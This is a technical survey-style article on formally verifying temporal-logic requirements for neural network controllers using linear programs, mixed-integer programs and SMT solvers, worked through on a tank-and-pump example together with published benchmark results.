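# Checking temporal logic specifications of neural controllers with linear programming

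## The task, and why the states cannot simply be listed

A neural controller is a trained neural network that steers another system. At every step, it maps an observation, such as a water level or the angle of a pole, to an action. The action changes the system, which then produces the next observation, so the controller and the system form a closed loop. Engineers usually test such a loop by simulation, which covers only as many runs as they have time for. The goal of formal verification is either to prove that every run meets the requirement or to find a concrete run that breaks it.

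Model checking is the classical way to produce such a proof automatically. It works on systems with finitely many states, and its simplest form visits each state in turn. The state of a neural closed loop is a vector of real numbers, so there are infinitely many states to visit. A family of newer techniques solves linear programs instead. They apply when the network and the system around it are piecewise linear, or when a piecewise linear model approximates them closely enough.

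*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) defines the task as deciding whether every path of a closed loop S that starts in an allowed initial state satisfies a formula φ of linear temporal logic. This includes every path that the surroundings can produce within their limits, for example through wind or a varying inflow. This version of the question does not involve probabilities, so a single path that violates φ makes the answer "no", however unlikely that path is.

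### A tank with a learned pump

A small example will do for most of what follows. A tank holds water at level x, somewhere between 0 and 10. In each step an amount w between 0 and 0.4 flows in, and nobody knows in advance how much. A learned pump removes 0.5·ReLU(x − 2), where ReLU(z) = max(0, z). That is a neural network with one neuron: the pump is idle up to level 2 and removes half of the excess above it. The next level is

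x' = x − 0.5·ReLU(x − 2) + w.

The specification has two halves. The tank must never overflow, and from some moment on the level must stay at or below 3.

If the tank starts full and the inflow stays at its maximum, the level goes 10, 6.4, 4.6, 3.7, 3.25, 3.025, 2.9125, and its distance to 2.8 halves at each step. This run behaves well, but it is one of uncountably many, since the starting level and each inflow can take any value in an interval.

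### Requirements about time

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977, is a language for describing properties of infinite runs. Its atoms are statements that are true or false of a single state. For real-valued systems, Hosseini and colleagues use linear inequalities c·x ≤ d as atoms, where c and d are constants. This allows x ≤ 3 but not x² ≤ 3. Formulas combine atoms using "and", "or", "not" and four operators that refer to time.

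| Operator | When it holds at time t | Example for the tank | True of every run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ○φ, "next" | φ holds at time t + 1 | ○(x ≤ 7) | Yes: one step leads to 6.4 at most |
| □φ, "always" | φ holds at t and at all later times | □(x ≤ 3) | No: a full tank breaks it at once |
| ◇φ, "eventually" | φ holds at t or at some later time | ◇(x ≤ 3) | Yes: within six steps |
| φ U ψ, "until" | ψ holds at t or at some later time, and φ at every moment from t until then | (x ≤ 7) U (x ≤ 3) | No: it fails from level 10, though it holds from 7 |

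The operators can be nested, so □◇φ means that φ holds infinitely often, and ◇□φ means that φ holds permanently from some time on. The tank's specification is therefore □(x ≤ 10) together with ◇□(x ≤ 3). In *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2025) give a single formula that requires an office robot to visit both offices infinitely often, never be in the conference room while the room is busy, and get to the break room at least once. Bollig (2026) points out in *Verification of Neural Networks* that specifications for controllers tend to mix time with arithmetic, and gives the example of a variable that must fall back below a threshold soon after each time it reaches it.

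A safety property, such as □(x ≤ 10), requires that something bad never happens. Any violation occurs at a definite moment, so the record up to that moment is enough to prove it. A liveness property, such as ◇(x ≤ 3), requires that something good eventually happens. No finite record can refute it, because the good event could still come later. "Until" combines both kinds, and in *Let a Neural Network Be Your Invariant*, Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues split a U b into the liveness property ◇b and a safety property that requires a to hold at every step before b first holds. Every property of infinite runs can be split into a safety part and a liveness part.

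A violation of liveness is thus an infinite run, and a checker needs a finite description of it. A finite system that violates a liveness requirement always has a violating run that is a lasso, meaning that it returns to an earlier state and can then repeat forever. A system with real-valued states may have none. For example, the tank violates the requirement ◇(x ≤ 2.8), because from level 10 with maximal inflow the level after t steps is 2.8 + 7.2/2ᵗ, which is always above 2.8. No lasso can show this violation, because a violating run must stay above 2.8, where the level falls at every step whatever the inflow and so never returns to an earlier value.

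### From formula to automaton

Model checkers search for a run that violates the formula, so they first negate it. The negation of ◇□(x ≤ 3) is □◇(x > 3), which means that the level exceeds 3 infinitely often. A Büchi automaton can recognise such runs. It has labelled transitions between finitely many states, one of them initial and some of them marked. It accepts an infinite sequence of labels if some path from the initial state with those labels passes through marked states infinitely often.

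Bollig's first example is a two-state automaton that accepts exactly the sequences in which the letter 1 occurs infinitely often. The same automaton works for the tank if 1 stands for x > 3 and 0 for x ≤ 3. Every 1 leads to the marked state and every 0 leads to the unmarked one. The automaton for the negated safety half, ◇(x > 10), also needs only two states. It stays in the first state until the level exceeds 10, then moves to the marked second state and remains there.

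Every LTL formula can be translated mechanically into an automaton. *Improving the Model Checking of Stutter-Invariant LTL Properties* (Ben Salem, 2014) presents a version in which each state is a contradiction-free set of subformulas that hold at the current moment. A set contains φ U ψ exactly when it contains ψ, or contains both φ and ○(φ U ψ). If a state contains ○φ, its successor must contain φ. The marking rules out paths on which ψ is postponed forever. A formula with n symbols has about n subformulas and so up to 2^O(n) such sets, which is the source of LTL's exponential complexity. The construction also produces more states than necessary, such as four for ◇p where two would do, and practical tools use better translations.

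Negation happens to make the tank's automaton simpler. Ben Salem notes that formulas of the form ◇□a have no deterministic Büchi automaton, meaning one with a single possible move from each state for each label. The automaton must be able to switch to a state that allows no further exceptions, at a moment that the earlier labels don't determine. The negated formula □◇(x > 3) doesn't need this switch.

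### Listing the states

Explicit model checking works on a product whose states each pair a system state with an automaton state. Each step of the product combines a system step with an automaton transition whose label fits. *Control Explicit—Data Symbolic Model Checking* (2013) lists what a program needs to do this: an initial state, a function that returns the successors of any state, and a test for marked states. The program must also store the product states and recognise those it has already visited. The property fails exactly when the product contains a cycle that is reachable from the initial states and passes through a marked state. The program returns the path to the cycle and the cycle itself, together called a lasso, as a counterexample.

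Nested depth-first search can find the cycle using two searches. The first looks for a marked state, and the second starts from that state and tries to return to it. Other algorithms use a single search that groups the states into strongly connected components, sets in which every state can reach every other. Both kinds can build the product on the fly, so they may find a violation before building most of it.

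Gaiser and Schwoon (2009) recall in *Comparison of Algorithms for Checking Emptiness on Büchi Automata* that the search takes time linear in the size of the product. Ben Salem gives the total as O(|K|·2^|φ|), where |K| is the size of the system and |φ| is the length of the formula. The difficulty comes from |K| rather than the exponential factor, because people write short specifications. The tank needs only two states per automaton.

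Listing the tank's states requires dividing the level into cells. A width of 0.2 gives 50 cells, and pairing them with the automaton's two states gives 100 product states. One cell has an arrow to another whenever some level in the first and some permitted inflow lead into the second. If each cell includes its upper edge and excludes its lower one, every cell above 3 has arrows only to lower cells, and no cell at or below 3 has an arrow to a cell above 3. No cycle passes through the marked state, so explicit checking is enough to show that ◇□(x ≤ 3) holds for the tank.

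The cell width matters, though. If the cells are 0.5 wide, a level of 3.5 can move to 3.15 and stay in the cell between 3 and 3.5. That cell then has an arrow to itself, and the checker reports a violation that does not occur in any real run.

And the count grows with every further variable. Two variables with 50 intervals each give 2,500 cells, three give 125,000, and six give 50⁶, about 1.6 × 10¹⁰. Six is not many: a single point that moves through space has three coordinates and three velocities. Controllers with memory are worse off still, because the memory is part of the state. One of the networks that Hosseini and colleagues verify has a recurrent layer of 16 units, and 50 intervals for each unit would make about 1.5 × 10²⁷ cells before the first physical variable enters. (A computer stores the tank's level as a 64-bit number, so strictly speaking the set of levels is finite. There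 are about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ such numbers between 0 and 10.)

### Describing sets of states

In the 1990s, symbolic model checking addressed this explosion by encoding each state as a string of bits and each set of states as a Boolean formula that is true for exactly the states in the set. A binary decision diagram (BDD) stores such a formula as a graph that branches on one bit at a time and keeps only one copy of identical branches, so a few hundred nodes may represent billions of states. Joining two formulas with "or" gives the union of their sets, and joining them with "and" gives the intersection.

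The search for a cycle changes accordingly. *Computing unsatisfiable cores for LTLf specifications* (2022) describes the standard procedure for a formula on its own, which is to build its automaton in symbolic form, compute the fair states (those from which some path passes through marked states infinitely often), and intersect them with the initial states. Model checkers do the same on the product, where an empty intersection means that no run violates the property. To find the fair states, the procedure starts with all states and repeatedly removes those that cannot reach a marked state in one or more steps without leaving the remaining set.

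BDDs give exact answers, but Giacobbe and colleagues warn that they often grow extremely large when they represent arithmetic. This is a problem for neural controllers, which consist almost entirely of multiplication and addition.

Bounded model checking instead uses a SAT solver, a program that looks for truth values that make a Boolean formula true. The formula contains k + 1 copies of the state, links each to the next by the transition rule, and requires the run to violate the property. For liveness properties, it also requires the last state to equal an earlier one, so that the run forms a lasso, a path ending in a loop. *Linear Encodings of Bounded LTL Model Checking* shows how to include the Büchi automaton in the formula too, and mentions work that extends the approach to systems with infinitely many states. If the solver finds no solution, no violation exists within k steps, but a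 longer run could still violate the property.

IC3, a later SAT-based algorithm, removes the limit for safety properties. It keeps a chain of sets, each of which contains all states that the system can reach within 1, 2, 3, … steps, and possibly others. When one of the sets contains a state that leads to a violation, the algorithm uses a one-step query to check whether any state in the previous set leads to it. If none does, the algorithm removes the violating state's predecessor from the set, along with as many similar states as the same argument covers. Once two neighbouring sets coincide, no step leads out of them, and the property holds for all time. According to Giacobbe and colleagues, IC3 falls short on liveness properties.

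### Linear programs, integer variables and SMT

A linear program (LP) is the problem of finding the largest or smallest value of a linear function of real variables under linear inequalities. LPs can be solved in polynomial time, and problems with many thousands of variables are routine. For example, while the tank's level x is between 2 and 10, the pump is running and the next level is 0.5x + 1 + w. To find the highest possible next level, we maximise 0.5x + 1 + w subject to 2 ≤ x ≤ 10 and 0 ≤ w ≤ 0.4, which gives 6.4. We can check this bound by hand, because adding half of the inequality x ≤ 10 to the inequality w ≤ 0.4 gives 0.5x + w ≤ 5.4, and adding 1 to both sides gives 6.4 on the right. The multipliers ½ and 1 are a certificate, which proves the bound for every level and every inflow in the range at once, without dividing the range into cells.

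Below level 2, the pump is idle and the next level is x + w, so this case needs a second LP, whose maximum is 2.4. A single LP cannot express "either the pump runs or it does not" because all its inequalities must hold at once. Two LPs are easy to solve for one neuron, but with n neurons there may be up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive neurons.

A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers, here 0 or 1. These variables represent the alternatives within a single program; for the tank, one of them records whether the pump runs. Solvers typically begin with a relaxation, an ordinary LP in which these variables may take any value between 0 and 1. If one of them is fractional in the solution, the solver splits the problem into two branches, with that variable fixed at 0 in one and at 1 in the other. It drops any branch whose LP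 bound shows that it cannot contain a better solution than the best found so far. Often the solver needs to explore only a small fraction of the branches, but in the worst case it goes through all combinations. Solving MILPs is NP-hard in general.

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver accepts any combination of "and", "or" and "not" over atoms that may be linear inequalities. A SAT solver chooses which atoms are true, and a second procedure, for linear arithmetic usually a variant of the simplex method for LPs, checks whether any real numbers fit that choice. If none do, the reason is passed back to the SAT solver as a new constraint, and the search continues. For the tank, one could ask for numbers with 0 ≤ x ≤ 10, 0 ≤ w ≤ 0.4 and x' > 10, where either x ≤ 2 and x' = x + w, or x > 2 and x' = 0.5x + 1 + w. The solver returns "unsatisfiable", which means that no single step leads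 to an overflow. MILP solvers can also answer questions like this one, although they are designed for optimization rather than for handling complex logic, as SMT solvers are.

### Coordinates and coefficients as unknowns

The unknowns in these programs are x, w and x', which are coordinates of a state and of the inflow, not cells. If the tank had six variables instead of one, the grid would grow from 50 cells to 1.6 × 10¹⁰, while the program would grow from three unknowns to perhaps twenty. Longer runs need proportionally more unknowns. Hosseini and colleagues show that a program for t steps needs at most t + 1 times as many variables as it takes to describe the loop once. The problem is still not easy, because the number of 0/1 variables grows at the same rate and each new one can double the work. The difficulty now depends mostly on how many neurons can switch between active and inactive,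 and much less on how finely one would have to divide the space.

The unknowns can also be the coefficients of a proof. Giacobbe and colleagues illustrate this with a six-bit counter c that starts at 0 and increases by one at each step, and the formula a U b, where a holds below 60 and b holds at 60. Their proof assigns each state a number, which falls with every step on the way to b, from 61 at c = 0 to 1 at c = 60. Listing these numbers takes a table of 61 entries, but the expression 61 − c gives them all with only two coefficients, which a solver can search for. In their own system the expression is a small neural network. MILP or SMT solvers choose its weights to fit sample transitions, and a separate check then covers all states. For the tank, the analogous unknowns would be the coefficients m and k in a quantity m·x + k that has to fall for as long as the level x is above 3.

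No choice of unknowns makes the general question answerable. Hosseini and colleagues prove that it is decidable, by MILP, for formulas that look only a fixed number of steps ahead. For formulas without a time limit they prove it undecidable, which means that no algorithm gives the right answer for every loop and every formula. Their proof relies on a controller with memory, since such networks can simulate any computer. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (2024) proves the same for the simpler question of whether a loop ever reaches a target set, even with a trivial system to control, a single initial state, and a ReLU network with whole-number weights and one hidden layer. *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks* (2021) shows that it is also undecidable whether a linear system with a ReLU controller is globally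 asymptotically stable, roughly whether it always settles down to its resting point. The proof uses an older theorem about systems that clip their values to the range from −1 to 1, which two ReLUs can do: ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1) − 1. A method for unlimited time can still settle particular loops, including the tank, but on some loops it will have to return "unknown" or never stop.

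## Writing the controller and its surroundings as linear constraints

Every method in this family starts by expressing one step of the closed loop as constraints for a solver. The constraints must cover both the controller and the system it controls, called the plant. In the tank example, the plant is already linear: x' = x − a + w, where a is the amount the pump removes. The only nonlinear part is the ReLU function in the controller.

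### One linear program per region

Each layer of a ReLU network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant vector, and then replaces every negative entry of the result with 0. A neuron is inactive if its entry is negative and active if its entry is positive. Setting an entry to 0 and leaving it unchanged are both linear operations, so for a fixed pattern of active and inactive neurons, the whole network is a linear map plus a constant. The inputs that produce a given pattern form an activation region, a set with flat sides defined by one linear inequality per neuron.

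The tank's single neuron switches at x = 2, so its two regions are the two cases from the earlier LPs:

- for x ≤ 2, x' = x + w;
- for x ≥ 2, x' = 0.5x + 1 + w.

Both regions include the level 2, where the formulas agree. Linear programs don't accept strict inequalities, so neighbouring regions always share their boundary.

To check a requirement, a program solves an LP in each region. Suppose the plant is x' = Ax + Ba and the controller equals Cx + d on some region. The requirement g·x' ≤ h then holds on that region if the maximum of g·(Ax + B(Cx + d)), subject to the region's inequalities, is at most h. Ferlez and Shoukry (2020), in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, use LPs of this form to check whether the system can leave a given set of states in one step.

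The amount of computation depends on the number of regions. In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron switches along a hyperplane, which is a point for one input, a line for two and a plane for three. With N neurons and n inputs, these hyperplanes cut the input space into at most C(N,0) + C(N,1) + … + C(N,n) regions, where C(N,k) is the number of ways to choose k of N things. For 100 neurons and two inputs this gives 5,051 regions, a tiny part of the 2¹⁰⁰ conceivable patterns, and an enumeration algorithm can find the patterns that occur without trying the others. But with six inputs the bound rises to about 1.3 × 10⁹, and with as many inputs as neurons it is 2ᴺ.

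Adding layers can greatly increase the number of linear pieces, even with a single input. Two neurons can compute the function 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½), which rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of the interval from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 on the second half. Feeding the output into a copy of the same layer repeats this rise and fall on each half, which doubles the number of linear pieces. Ten such layers contain 20 neurons and produce 1,024 pieces, whereas 20 neurons in one layer can produce at most 21.

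### Why the exact problem is hard

A cleverer way of counting regions would not remove the difficulty. Ferlez and Shoukry cite a 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. The problem is to find an input and an output of the network that together satisfy a list of linear constraints, such as those describing a violation. "NP-complete" means that a proposed solution is easy to check, but a fast algorithm for finding solutions would also solve thousands of other problems that have no known fast algorithm.

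Checking is easy because it suffices to name the activation region in which the violation lies. One LP then confirms it.

For the other half, take 3-SAT, the problem of finding truth values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "p or not q or r". A short encoding represents each truth value by a network input between 0 and 1, and turns this clause into the inequality p + (1 − q) + r ≥ 1. The encoding must also force each input to be exactly 0 or 1, since otherwise p = q = r = ½ would count as a solution. It does this with one neuron per variable, by requiring the output p − ReLU(2p − 1) to be 0. This output equals p up to ½ and 1 − p above it, so it is 0 only at p = 0 and p = 1. A verifier that quickly finds an input satisfying all these constraints has quickly solved the 3-SAT problem.

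The encoding needs one input for every Boolean variable, so it does not rule out fast algorithms for networks with few inputs. Ferlez and Shoukry prove that such algorithms exist for networks with one hidden layer. The algorithms run in time polynomial in the number of neurons when the number of inputs is fixed, but the exponent grows with the number of inputs. The bound on running time is therefore much lower for a controller that reads four physical quantities than for one that reads a camera image.

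### One 0/1 variable per neuron

The second option puts all regions into one mixed-integer linear program and leaves the search to the solver. Let z be the number that enters a ReLU and y the number that leaves it, and suppose that z always lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues (2025), in *Polyhedral Enclosures*, use the following standard encoding, with a variable b that is 0 or 1:

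y ≥ z,  y ≥ 0,  y ≤ u·b,  y ≤ z − l·(1 − b).

If b = 1, the last inequality becomes y ≤ z, which together with y ≥ z gives y = z. Since y cannot be negative, this requires z ≥ 0. If b = 0, the third inequality forces y to be 0, and y ≥ z then requires z ≤ 0. These are the two branches of the ReLU, so the encoding is exact. It is usually called the "big-M" encoding, after the large constant M that textbooks use in place of l and u.

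The tank's level x ranges from 0 to 10, so z = x − 2 lies between −2 and 8. The constraints are y ≥ x − 2, y ≥ 0, y ≤ 8b, y ≤ x − 2b and x' = x − 0.5y + w.

Writing the program requires bounds l and u for every neuron. Interval arithmetic computes them quickly by carrying the smallest and largest possible value of each neuron from layer to layer. The bounds get looser with depth because interval arithmetic ignores that neurons in the same layer depend on the same inputs. Loose bounds are still correct, but they weaken the LPs that the solver uses to discard branches, and very large constants also worsen rounding errors. Tight bounds can eliminate variables. If l is at least 0 or u is at most 0, the neuron cannot switch, and a single linear equation replaces the four inequalities.

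Akinwande and colleagues measured the effect of better bounds. For a controller with three hidden layers of 100 neurons, which steers a cart in the benchmark TORA, a more careful bounding method reduced the number of neurons that need a 0/1 variable from 126 to 53 but shortened the running time by only 13%. For a car model whose controller has a single hidden layer, the same method removed no variables. Adding a hundred inequalities that tighten the solver's relaxation cut the time on TORA from 520 to 305 seconds but lengthened it on the car model from 1,949 to 2,285 seconds.

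A network's size is a rather poor predictor of how long verification will take or whether the MILP will finish. When Akinwande and colleagues trained a new TORA controller with the same architecture as the original by imitating a conventional controller, the running time fell from 562 seconds to 2. Doubling the neurons in each layer raised it only to 3 seconds. They suspect that the new networks are better conditioned.

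### A single linear program with slack

The third option gives up exactness and keeps only linear inequalities. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, replaces each ReLU by

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l).

On a graph of y against z, these inequalities describe a triangle. The two branches of the ReLU form its lower sides, and the line from (l, 0) to (u, u) forms its upper side. The true output always lies in the triangle, but so do many values that the ReLU would not produce. Letting b take any value between 0 and 1 in the big-M encoding gives the same triangle, so a MILP solver begins with this relaxation.

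The relaxation uses one variable and three inequalities per neuron, and the whole network becomes one LP. For the tank, the upper side of the triangle is y ≤ 0.8x. At level 2 the pump is actually idle, but the relaxation allows y to be as high as 1.6, and so a next level as low as 1.2. This doesn't affect the overflow check, because the highest next level requires the smallest y, and the lower sides of the triangle are exact. The single relaxed LP gives a maximum next level of 6.4, the same as the two exact LPs.

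The relaxation gives a loose bound when a requirement depends on the difference between neurons. For example, if a network has one input x between −1 and 1, two neurons y₁ = ReLU(x) and y₂ = ReLU(x), and the output y₁ − y₂, its output is always 0. The triangle for each neuron is y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y ≤ (x + 1)/2. At x = 0 these inequalities allow any value from 0 to 0.5, and the LP does not require y₁ and y₂ to be equal. The LP's maximum is therefore 0.5, reached at y₁ = 0.5 and y₂ = 0.

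Suppose the requirement is that the output never exceeds 0.4. The requirement holds, but the relaxation cannot prove it. Running the real network on the LP's solution, x = 0, gives 0, so the apparent violation is false. This check doesn't prove the requirement, because it doesn't rule out a violation at another input.

Splitting the input range at x = 0 makes the LP bound exact. On the left half both neurons are inactive and the output is 0 − 0, and on the right half both are active and the output is x − x, so solving one LP on each half gives the true maximum of 0. Splitting at x = 0.5 instead leaves a gap of 1/3 on the left part. In general, the triangle's height at the switching point is u·|l|/(u + |l|), which is 0 only when one of the bounds is 0.

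Ehlers also tightens the bounds with the relaxation itself. He first adds the constraints that describe a violation. Then he minimises and maximises the value of every neuron over the relaxed program, which takes two LPs per neuron, and rebuilds the triangles with the new l and u. For the two identical neurons and the limit of 0.4, this rules out a violation without any split. The original relaxation allows an output of 0.4 or more only for x between −0.2 and 0.2, and the triangles rebuilt for that range allow a difference of at most 0.1. Tightening cannot prove that the output never exceeds 0, however, because a violation may then be arbitrarily small, and assuming one does not narrow the range of x. For questions that tightening leaves open, Ehlers combines the relaxation with a SAT solver, which keeps the search exact by fixing neurons one after another as active or inactive. Before each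 new decision, an LP in which the undecided neurons are still relaxed tests whether the current choices can lead to a solution. If they can't, the SAT solver shortens the search by discarding all the patterns that contain them.

### When the plant is not piecewise linear

The equations for most physical systems contain sines, products or square roots, which piecewise linear functions cannot represent exactly. The usual remedy is to bound each of these functions above and below with piecewise linear ones.

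Suppose the tank also leaks at a rate proportional to √x. Between levels 1 and 9, the straight line through the end points of the curve √x, 1 + (x − 1)/4, never rises above the curve. The tangent with the same slope touches the curve at x = 4 and lies 0.25 above that line. The constraints then allow any value between the two lines, a band of height 0.25 that contains the true value. With two pieces that meet at x = 4, the bands are only about 0.083 and 0.05 high. For smooth functions, halving the width of a piece cuts the height of its band to roughly a quarter, but choosing between pieces requires more 0/1 variables.

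Functions of several variables need more work. OvertPoly, an algorithm by Akinwande and colleagues, breaks a formula such as v·cos(θ), which gives the forward speed of a car with velocity v and steering angle θ, into functions of a single variable and encloses those first. It divides each curve where its curvature changes sign, draws secants on one side and tangents on the other, and places the break points to minimize the area between bound and curve. It then puts the enclosures on a common grid and combines them at the grid points. For a sum, it adds the lower bounds together and the upper bounds together.

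The linear encoding loses precision on products, because the product of two linear functions is not linear. In its basic form, OvertPoly replaces both factors by constant ranges on each grid cell and multiplies the ranges. If two factors p and q both lie between 0 and 1, this shows only that pq lies between 0 and 1. A tighter alternative, the McCormick envelope, uses the four inequalities pq ≥ 0, pq ≥ p + q − 1, pq ≤ p and pq ≤ q. At p = q = ½, where the product is ¼, they restrict pq to the range from 0 to ½. After five steps on the car model, the set of possible states computed with the McCormick version had 56% less volume than the set computed with constant ranges, and took 24 seconds to compute instead of 20.

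Finally, OvertPoly divides the grid into simplices, which are triangles in two dimensions and tetrahedra in three. It assigns a 0/1 variable to each simplex, writes the state as a weighted average of the chosen simplex's corners, and uses the same weights to average the lower and upper bounds at those corners. The function value must lie between these two averages. The resulting MILP can be combined directly with the big-M encoding of the controller. Numbering the m simplices in binary reduces the number of 0/1 variables from m to about log₂ m, but this cut the time on TORA only modestly, from 520 to 354 seconds.

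Akinwande and colleagues compared OvertPoly with two older tools. OVERTVerify also solves MILPs, but it writes sums and products as separate constraints instead of combining the enclosures beforehand. CORA propagates curved sets of states through the network and the plant without integer search. The table gives the time in seconds to verify each benchmark over its run of 20 or 50 steps. The last column shows how much larger OvertPoly's final set of states is than OVERTVerify's.

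| Benchmark | State variables | Hidden layers | OvertPoly | OVERTVerify | CORA | Extra volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 2 × 25 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5% |
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 × 20 | 12 | 111 | 4.8 | 1.5% |
| TORA | 4 | 3 × 100 | 562 | 984 | not verified | 3.5% |
| Car | 4 | 1 × 500 | 3,941 | 16,348 | crashed | 59% |

CORA is fastest where it succeeds, but its sets are much looser. On the pendulum they have 35 times the volume of OVERTVerify's, and on TORA they are too large to prove the property. OvertPoly loses little precision on the first three benchmarks but considerably more on the car, whose equations contain products. On a six-variable aircraft model with more products, OvertPoly's sets were several orders of magnitude larger than OVERTVerify's after 20 steps, although OVERTVerify had taken more than three hours by the third step. Much of OvertPoly's speed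 comes from exploiting sparsity. In the cruise-control benchmark, each equation involves only two or three of the six variables, and when Akinwande and colleagues ignored this, the time rose from 12 to 186 seconds.

An enclosure contains all true behaviours of the plant, so a proof for the enclosure also holds for the plant. A violation, however, may use a value inside the band that the plant never takes, and the overestimate grows when each step starts from the enlarged set of the previous step. OvertPoly starts from a discrete-time model, which engineers often obtain by approximating a differential equation. The enclosure does not cover the error from this approximation, so that error needs its own bound, which can enter the constraints as an additional disturbance like the inflow w.

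### Memory and discrete actions

A controller with memory carries a vector h from one step to the next. If it computes h' = ReLU(Vh + Wx + c) and derives the action from h' by a linear map, all the encodings above still apply, with the pair (x, h) as the state. They need bounds on every neuron, and therefore on the memory too. The height of the tank bounds the water level, but a memory unit that keeps adding to itself may have no upper limit, so the analyst has to prove one or restrict the claim to a fixed number of steps. Gated networks such as LSTMs multiply the outputs of smooth functions, so they need the same kind of enclosures as a nonlinear plant.

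Many controllers choose from a short list of actions, such as "push left" and "push right". The network computes a score sᵢ for each action i, and the controller takes the action with the highest score, so it can take action i only where sᵢ ≥ sⱼ for every other action j. These inequalities are linear within an activation region, so the program needs one extra case, or one 0/1 variable, per action. Bollig breaks ties in favour of the lowest-numbered action, which would require strict inequalities. Allowing every tied action is safe, because it only adds behaviours. If a later calculation uses the highest score itself, the identity max(s₁, s₂) = ReLU(s₁ − s₂) + s₂ reduces it to an ordinary neuron.

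### Controllers designed for few linear programs

A designer can choose a controller with few regions instead of improving the encoding. The main proposals for doing this date from 2020 to 2023.

Ferlez and Shoukry study two-level lattice networks. Such a network computes N linear functions of the input, takes the minimum within each of M groups of them, and outputs the largest of these minima. The tank's pump has this form, since 0.5·ReLU(x − 2) is the maximum of 0 and 0.5x − 1. The output equals one of the N linear functions and can switch to another only where the two are equal. These switches therefore lie on at most N(N − 1)/2 hyperplanes, which a program can compute directly from the weights. With 64 linear functions, there are at most 2,016 hyperplanes, which divide a two-dimensional input space into at most about two million regions.

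For a fixed number n of inputs, Ferlez and Shoukry's verification algorithm takes polynomial time, but the bound contains the factor N²ⁿ⁺³, which is N⁷ for two inputs and N¹⁵ for six. Their experiments use two inputs. They also point out that lattice networks can represent every continuous piecewise linear function, but that replacing some deep networks would require an exponentially larger lattice. In those cases, the exponential growth moves from the verification to the size of the network.

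In *Polynomial-Time Reachability for LTI Systems with Two-Level Lattice Neural Network Controllers*, Ferlez and Shoukry (2022) apply their later tool, L-TLLBox, to linear plants. L-TLLBox computes a box around all possible next states, switching between exact computation and an approximation based on how steeply the controller can change. On the same lattice networks, it ran up to 5,000 times faster than NNV, a general-purpose tool, and its boxes had between 0.08 and 1.42 times the area of NNV's. The comparison favours L-TLLBox in one respect, because NNV accepts ordinary networks and does not use the lattice structure.

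Tian, Zhi and colleagues, in *Boosting Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning via Piece-wise Linear Decision Neural Networks*, go further and fix the regions before training. Their tool LinCon divides the state space into a grid. The network receives only the cell that contains the current state, and outputs the coefficients of a linear control law for that cell. After training, a short table of linear laws replaces the network exactly. In four tasks that they report in detail, LinCon needed 1 to 16 cells to reach the required reward, whereas policies with one constant action per cell needed 4 to 412.

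Tian and colleagues' plants follow nonlinear differential equations, so they passed the linear laws to Flow*, a tool for such systems, instead of using linear programs for the verification. LinCon verified all 26 of their test cases, against 20 for the tool Polar and 9 for Verisig 2.0, which does not handle ReLU networks. The largest speedup was 438-fold, with LinCon taking 3.3 seconds and Verisig 2.0 taking 1,443. These figures compare different controllers trained for the same task, so they measure the benefit of choosing another controller, not of verifying a given one faster. In their hardest case, a quadrotor with 12 state variables, a single cell sufficed, so the verified controller was one linear law. This suggests that the task hardly needed a neural network.

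Both designs require control over the training. The more recent OvertPoly accepts ordinary ReLU networks and handles the difficulty through the encoding instead. Only this approach works for verifying a controller that already exists.

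## Checking a specification over a fixed number of steps

The constraints from the previous section describe one step of the closed loop. To describe k steps, a program makes k copies of them, gives each copy its own variables, and uses the next state of each copy as the current state of the one after it. This is the unrolling used in bounded model checking, with linear constraints in place of Boolean formulas. A solver then searches for a run that breaks the requirement. Any solution is a counterexample that gives every state and action in the run. If there is no solution, the requirement holds for every run of k steps.

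Six steps of the tank need 25 unknowns: seven levels x₀ to x₆, six inflows, six pump neurons and six 0/1 variables. Suppose the level must reach 3 or lower within six steps. A run violates this requirement if all seven levels are above 3. To avoid strict inequalities, the program adds one more unknown, s, and maximises it subject to xᵢ ≥ 3 + s for every i from 0 to 6. If the maximum is positive, some run violates the requirement.

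The maximum of s is −0.0875, so the requirement holds. The run that comes closest to a violation starts from a full tank with maximal inflow and is at 2.9125 after six steps. If the limit is five steps, the same run ends at 3.025, the maximum of s is 0.025, and the solver returns the run as a counterexample.

The six 0/1 variables add almost no computation here. In a run whose levels are all at least 3, the pump is always on, so all six variables must be 1 and a plain LP remains. The proof that this LP has no solution is again a list of multipliers: 1/64 for the inequality x₀ ≤ 10, and 1/32, 1/16, 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and 1 for the limits on the six inflows. Adding the weighted inequalities and using the step equations gives x₆ ≤ 2.9125, which contradicts x₆ ≥ 3.

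### From formula to solver

A bounded formula covers only a fixed number of steps. Its temporal operators have a limit k and abbreviate combinations of the "next" operator, ○. The formula ○ⁱφ means that φ holds after i steps.

| Bounded formula | Written out with "next" |
|---|---|
| □≤k φ | φ and ○φ and ○²φ and … and ○ᵏφ |
| ◇≤k φ | φ or ○φ or ○²φ or … or ○ᵏφ |
| φ U≤k ψ | ψ, or (φ and ○ψ), or (φ and ○φ and ○²ψ), and so on up to ○ᵏψ |

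Negation can be moved inside "next", because "not ○φ" means the same as "○ not φ". Every bounded formula therefore reduces to linear inequalities at particular steps, joined by "and" and "or". The decidability proof by Hosseini and colleagues depends on this reduction.

The solver needs the negated formula, which swaps "and" and "or". A violation of an "eventually" formula such as ◇≤6 (x ≤ 3) requires seven inequalities to all hold, which suits an LP. An "always" formula such as □≤6 (x ≤ 3) is slightly more work to encode, because a violation requires only one of seven inequalities to hold. This takes either seven separate programs or seven more 0/1 variables dᵢ, with xᵢ ≥ 3dᵢ and at least one dᵢ equal to 1.

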